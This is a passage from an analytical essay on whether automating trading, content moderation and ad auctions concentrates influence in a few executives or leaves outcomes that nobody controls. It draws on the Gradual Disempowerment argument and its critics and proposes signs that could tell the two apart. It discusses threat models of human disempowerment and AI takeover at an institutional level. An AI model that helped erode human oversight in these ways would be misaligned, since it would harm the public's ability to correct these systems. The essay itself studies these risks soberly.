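| Both | 0.4 | 20 | 0.02 | About 222 times as much |

In the last row, humans together have lost more than half of their influence, but 20 of them have 222 times as much as they started with. Those 20 have little reason to notice the loss, because total human influence would have to fall below 0.0018, a drop of 99.8%, before any of them had less than at the start. The people who run an automated system are therefore poorly placed to judge whether humans are losing influence over it.

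The missing 0.5 did not necessarily go to one powerful machine. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes power concentration from a "power shift", in which many actors still hold power but none of them is human. In trading or advertising, there may be no actor at all, only a pattern in old data or a reaction between two firms' programs. *human empowerment in an ai society* uses "disempowerment" more loosely, for any case where people lose influence over their lives or the systems they take part in, even if a few other people gain it.

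The numbers also depend on which outcomes one counts. The owner of a trading firm who sets a profit target and a loss limit may largely determine how much the firm can lose in a year, but have no influence over which share it buys at 10.14 on a Tuesday. Her score could be high for the yearly loss and close to zero for the purchase. Anyone who claims that humans have lost control therefore has to specify which outcomes they mean.

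### Losing influence without anyone taking it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence piece by piece without any AI system seeking power. They say economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. They think this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

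When machines do the work, institutions depend less on workers. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may fall behind one that doesn't, so each firm has a reason to reduce people's role. Even if every program does exactly what its owner asked, the overall result can move away from what people want.

Disempowerment could be only relative, with people staying comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but having less and less influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

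Automated trading, moderation and advertising could at most be a small, early part of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues name trading and product recommendation among the few choices that people had already handed to software, and say that individuals still guided most economic activity. Moderation matters more to their argument because they list it among the ways people deliberately guide culture, so a platform that automates moderation automates one of those controls.

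### Owners who can still change their systems

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of this story either depend on misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from what the people in charge want) or end with a few humans holding power. If software owns nothing, its earnings go to its owner, who can change or replace it if the results are bad for them. An argument that the owners lose out too would have to identify a pressure strong enough to make a few dozen heads of companies and governments give up control against their own interests. The post says this could happen even if engineers solved alignment, but its guess is that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power. That figure is a hunch, and the post describes itself as rough notes.

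Ownership doesn't guarantee that anyone is in control, though. A person with shares in forty companies knows little about what any of them is doing, and chief executives don't follow most of what happens inside their own firms. An executive who notices a harmful practice can stop it only at her own company, and her competitors will continue it if it is profitable.

Critics can answer that shareholders do well out of companies they know nothing about. In Aghion and Tirole's model, α measures how well somebody else's choices suit a person, and a shareholder's α is usually high because the company wants profit too. The model has no term for outsiders, such as a Facebook user who loses her savings to a scam ad. Kulveit and colleagues in effect predict that institutions' aims will move away from the wishes of people like her as the institutions stop needing them. α can fall for the public while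 staying high for the owners, and the result is then concentration of power.

Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Facebook's 2018 ranking formula did what its designers had written, and publishers responded with angrier posts. The formula was aligned if alignment means that software does what its developer asks, yet its makers did not control the outcome. If software must instead serve people's considered interests in every situation, the formula was badly misaligned. But that standard is so demanding that the claim that disempowerment requires misalignment becomes nearly true by definition, and therefore uninformative.

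*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also disputes that handing over decisions is a loss, because software that is well aligned and more competent than people could increase their effective control. This is possible if control means reliably achieving one's goals, and Airbnb's gains from testing are a modest example.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, worries more about the owners keeping control than about their losing it. Its *Extreme power concentration* treats rule by a few people as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. The reasoning resembles the case of the 500 moderators whose cooperation an executive no longer needs. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its leaders had to convince them that the work was at least acceptable. Leaders with an AI workforce would have fewer people to convince, and they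 could also use that workforce to make their power hard to undo. Total human influence might stay at 0.9 throughout, so checking only whether humans were still in control would not reveal the problem.

### How much control people had before

Both worries assume that ordinary people had influence to lose, but many had little. 80,000 Hours points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. A commenter on *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* calls the distribution of power among humans "very lumpy" already. Even in a democracy, a majority of citizens who wanted a company to switch off a data centre could not count on getting their way, regardless of how clever the company's software is.

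The same doubt applies to the workers whom automation replaced. Moderators followed rules that others had written. Traders worked within mandates that limited what they could buy and how much they could risk. If these rules settled nearly every decision, software took little control from the workers.

Allowing for this changes the illustration considerably. Suppose that before automation 20 executives already held 0.8 of the influence and the other 9,980 people shared 0.1. If the same 20 executives hold 0.9 afterwards, each one's share has grown by an eighth, rather than to 500 times its former size.

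Economists summarize such differences in one number, which they use to judge how many firms effectively compete in a market. Applied to people, the method squares each person's share of the total, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the sum. For 10,000 equal people the result is 10,000. For the unequal starting point it is about 25, because the 9,980 people with almost nothing add very little to the sum. Automation then reduces the effective number of people in charge from 25 to 20, which hardly concentrates power.

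If everyone starts equal, the ending in which 20 people hold 0.4 means that each of the 20 has gained enormously. From this starting point, the same ending means that each executive has lost half of what she had and nobody has gained. The first history is a mixture of concentration and disempowerment, and the second is almost pure disempowerment, so a claim about what automation did to power can only be as accurate as its estimate of who had power before.

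Some evidence suggests that the rules left people more discretion than they seemed to. Kulveit and colleagues draw on studies of front-line officials to argue that a law may be rigid on paper but the people who apply it use their judgement. Noble's machinists slowed the machines that management had programmed, and Nick Leeson bet without his employers' permission. But these are stories of people who stretched or broke the rules, and they do not show how much the typical moderator or trader decided. If a moderator reads 200 posts a day and the rulebook clearly settles 190 of them, she uses her judgement on the other ten. Those ten are 5% of the posts, but probably a larger share of the ones people argue about.

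The objection is strongest for everyday decisions like these and weaker for refusals. On most days a moderator decides ten doubtful posts, but when an executive gives an order the team dislikes, the moderators can obstruct it. This power barely shows in daily figures, because an executive who expects resistance may never give the order. Automation removes it along with the moderators' everyday decisions. Moderators therefore probably had little influence in normal times but a good deal more over the rare order they would have refused.

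### Trading, moderation and advertising compared

| | Who lost influence | Who gained it | What nobody now decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Traders who judged prices and timing | Quants, risk managers and owners | Single trades by learned models; how different firms' programs react to one another |
| Moderation | Moderators, over doubtful posts and over orders they disliked | Managers who set rules and thresholds; to some extent regulators and appeal bodies | Where a vague word such as "hateful" ends, unless somebody checks |
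| Advertising | Ad buyers, over where an ad appears | Executives who set ban thresholds and revenue limits | Which person sees which ad, and any skew that results |

Automation took over each firm's choice of its own trades. It did not take control of share prices from anyone, because those had always come from thousands of traders' separate choices. Min and Borch found a few years ago that algorithms at most firms still carried out instructions that people had defined. At those firms, the traders' influence was concentrated among the people who wrote the instructions. At a firm such as Tyler Capital, which trades on strategies that no person wrote, some of that influence went to nobody, although staff still set the limits and could stop the system. Kulveit and colleagues warn that markets might one day move too fast for people to take part. Knight Capital's staff faced that problem in 2012,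 and the firm was ruined, but the rest of the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe has not happened.

In the moderation example, the owner's instruction to remove "hateful" posts settled about nine removals in ten, and it would have settled about as many if 500 moderators had carried it out. Automation therefore gives the owner no more control on ordinary days, though it does remove the risk that moderators will refuse an order. The model now settles the remaining tenth, which the moderators used to settle, and this is disempowerment on a small scale.

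He can also gain the missing tenth of the influence by checking the removals and correcting the instruction. Disempowerment then becomes concentration of power, because the influence returns to a human, but not to one of the people who had it before. Appeals give part of the influence to other people. When a user in the EU wins a case before an outside body, someone who does not work for the platform has made the decision about her post.

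Advertising differs from both because most of the decisions are new. Suppose an ad buyer used to choose 100 placements a year and now sets up 100 campaigns, and in each one software makes a million choices about who sees the ad. She makes as many decisions as before, but they are a far smaller share of the total. This resembles relative disempowerment, except that she may be happy with it, since she wanted customers and never wanted to choose each viewer herself.

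A few people at Meta hold influence that no ad buyer ever had, through numbers such as the 95% fraud threshold and the limit on lost revenue. They could have gained it without anyone at the company seeking it. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes power that somebody seeks from power that gathers in a few places as a by-product. The growth of ad auctions mostly produced the second kind, although the executives then had to decide how to use it. Nobody decided, for example, that a landlord's ad would reach mostly women. Once the government required a correction, people chose how much skew to allow, but a learned module still determines which viewer gets the higher bid.

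The table leaves out the public's influence. An ad usually earns nothing unless somebody responds to it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that as long as people have the money, their demand limits what machines can profitably supply, and that people will tend to copy others who visibly benefit from their choices. Meta's scam ads are a difficult case for this argument, because they also depended on human responses and got enough to bring in billions of dollars.

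### Whether one leads to the other

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People who hand over decisions may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss is permanent only if authority passes to AI, people lose meaningful agency as a result, and no realistic way of getting it back remains. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. In the three sectors, plenty of evidence shows that authority has passed to AI, and some shows that people's agency has shrunk. Most of the evidence on the third step suggests that people can still regain control, as when Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero and Meta corrected its housing ads.

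Still, concentration can cause disempowerment by reducing the number of people who examine decisions. If one person can examine 200 decisions a day, 10,000 people can examine two million and 20 people can examine 4,000. The 20 must rely on thresholds, samples and fixed limits for the other 99.8%. If those work badly, the 20 have formal authority over all two million decisions but really control only a few thousand. A small group also has fewer people who will bring it bad news, and can dismiss them more easily, as Musk did at Twitter.

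Competition can have a similar effect even where every owner understands her own system. Suppose two trading firms each earn $10 million a year using models they can explain. If one switches to opaque models, it earns $15 million and the other earns $2 million. If both switch, their advantages cancel, the market becomes more prone to sudden falls, and each earns $6 million. Each firm earns more by switching whatever the other does, because 15 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 2. Both therefore switch and end up poorer, a result neither of them chose.

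Firms that face each other year after year can sometimes escape this. Each sticks to explainable models for as long as the other does, and switches for good if the other switches. A firm that keeps to this arrangement gets 10 every year, while one that breaks it gets 15 once and 6 in every later year. Keeping to it is better if a dollar next year is worth at least 56 cents to the firm today. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects the leaders of the main AI companies and states to be in this position, with few parties, repeated dealings, and AI tools that help them coordinate. Such an arrangement is harder in trading because there are many firms and they guard their code, which makes it hard to see a switch and punish it.

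Concentrating control can also prevent disempowerment. Two owners can agree on a limit more easily than two hundred, and a single owner can halt her system without asking anyone. Spreading control over more firms makes each less powerful but makes the outcome depend more on interactions between their programs, as in the Flash Crash. A regulator might break up a dominant platform to reduce its power and find that nobody can steer the combined effects of six competing feeds. Putting one company in charge of safety so that someone is responsible carries the opposite risk, that nobody will be able to remove it.

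Influence can also pass to a few people because most others have already lost theirs. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can ignore their citizens more easily because they do not depend on taxing them. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* offers Norway, which grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, as a counterexample, but concedes that it is a single case. Inside a company, engineers whose work AI agents have taken over are a little like the oil state's citizens. They can still object to a decision, but the company can ignore them more easily.

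### Signs that would separate them

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for instance by the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, or the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. They leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence. Counting automated decisions cannot answer that question, because software makes practically all the decisions in Meta's ad auction and would do so whether Meta's executives had full control of the auction or none. It is more useful to look at what happens when people try to change something.

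| Sign | If a few people hold the influence | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Success in predicting what a change will do | Clearly better than guessing | About as good as guessing |
| Time needed to reverse a change | Short, and the effects go away too | Long, or the effects stay |
| Number of people able to alter the important settings | Small | Any number, since altering them achieves little |
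| Remedies found but refused | Some, each with a person who refused | None, because the remedies people try do not work |

Prediction is the easiest to test. Before each online experiment, the team writes down whether it expects the change to raise or lower some measure, and later compares its forecasts with the results. Among 100 changes that turned out to have a clear effect, someone guessing by coin toss would get about 50 right, and 60 or more only about 3% of the time. Bad forecasts alone don't show disempowerment, because a team can still test its changes and withdraw the failures, as Airbnb's did. A team that forecasts badly and is also slow to reverse its changes has much less control.

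The time to reverse a change should be measured until its effects are gone, not just until an engineer restores the old setting. On X, for example, switching off the ranking algorithm probably doesn't undo its effect on whom people follow. Some effects may never disappear.

Counting everyone who can change a system's settings can overstate how many people control it. Thousands of engineers can run experiments on Meta's ad system, but only a few people set the limits by which the company judges those experiments. Suppose one executive has half of the influence over a system and 1,000 engineers share the other half equally. By the formula above, the effective number of people in charge is about four, though an access list would show 1,001. Estimating the shares would require looking at disputes to see whose view prevailed, since permission to change a number gives an engineer little influence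 if a manager will change it back.

The strongest evidence that a person had control is that they refused a remedy that would have worked. Examples include Meta's decision not to verify every advertiser and Zuckerberg's reluctance to remove the reshare boost. A manager who rejects a proposal that would have failed shows only that she had formal authority.

The same system can also show some signs of concentrated power and others of disempowerment, as we would expect if both were present. At Twitter in February 2023, for example, Musk could get the most important setting changed within a day, but nobody could settle why the feed had treated his posts as it did.

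Companies could check for all four signs in their own records of forecasts, withdrawn changes, disputes and rejected proposals. Outsiders see much less, and they learn of refused remedies mainly through leaks or court orders. A leak is more likely to make news if it shows an executive turning down a fix than if it shows a team unable to find one. The public record therefore probably makes people at these companies look more in control than they are.
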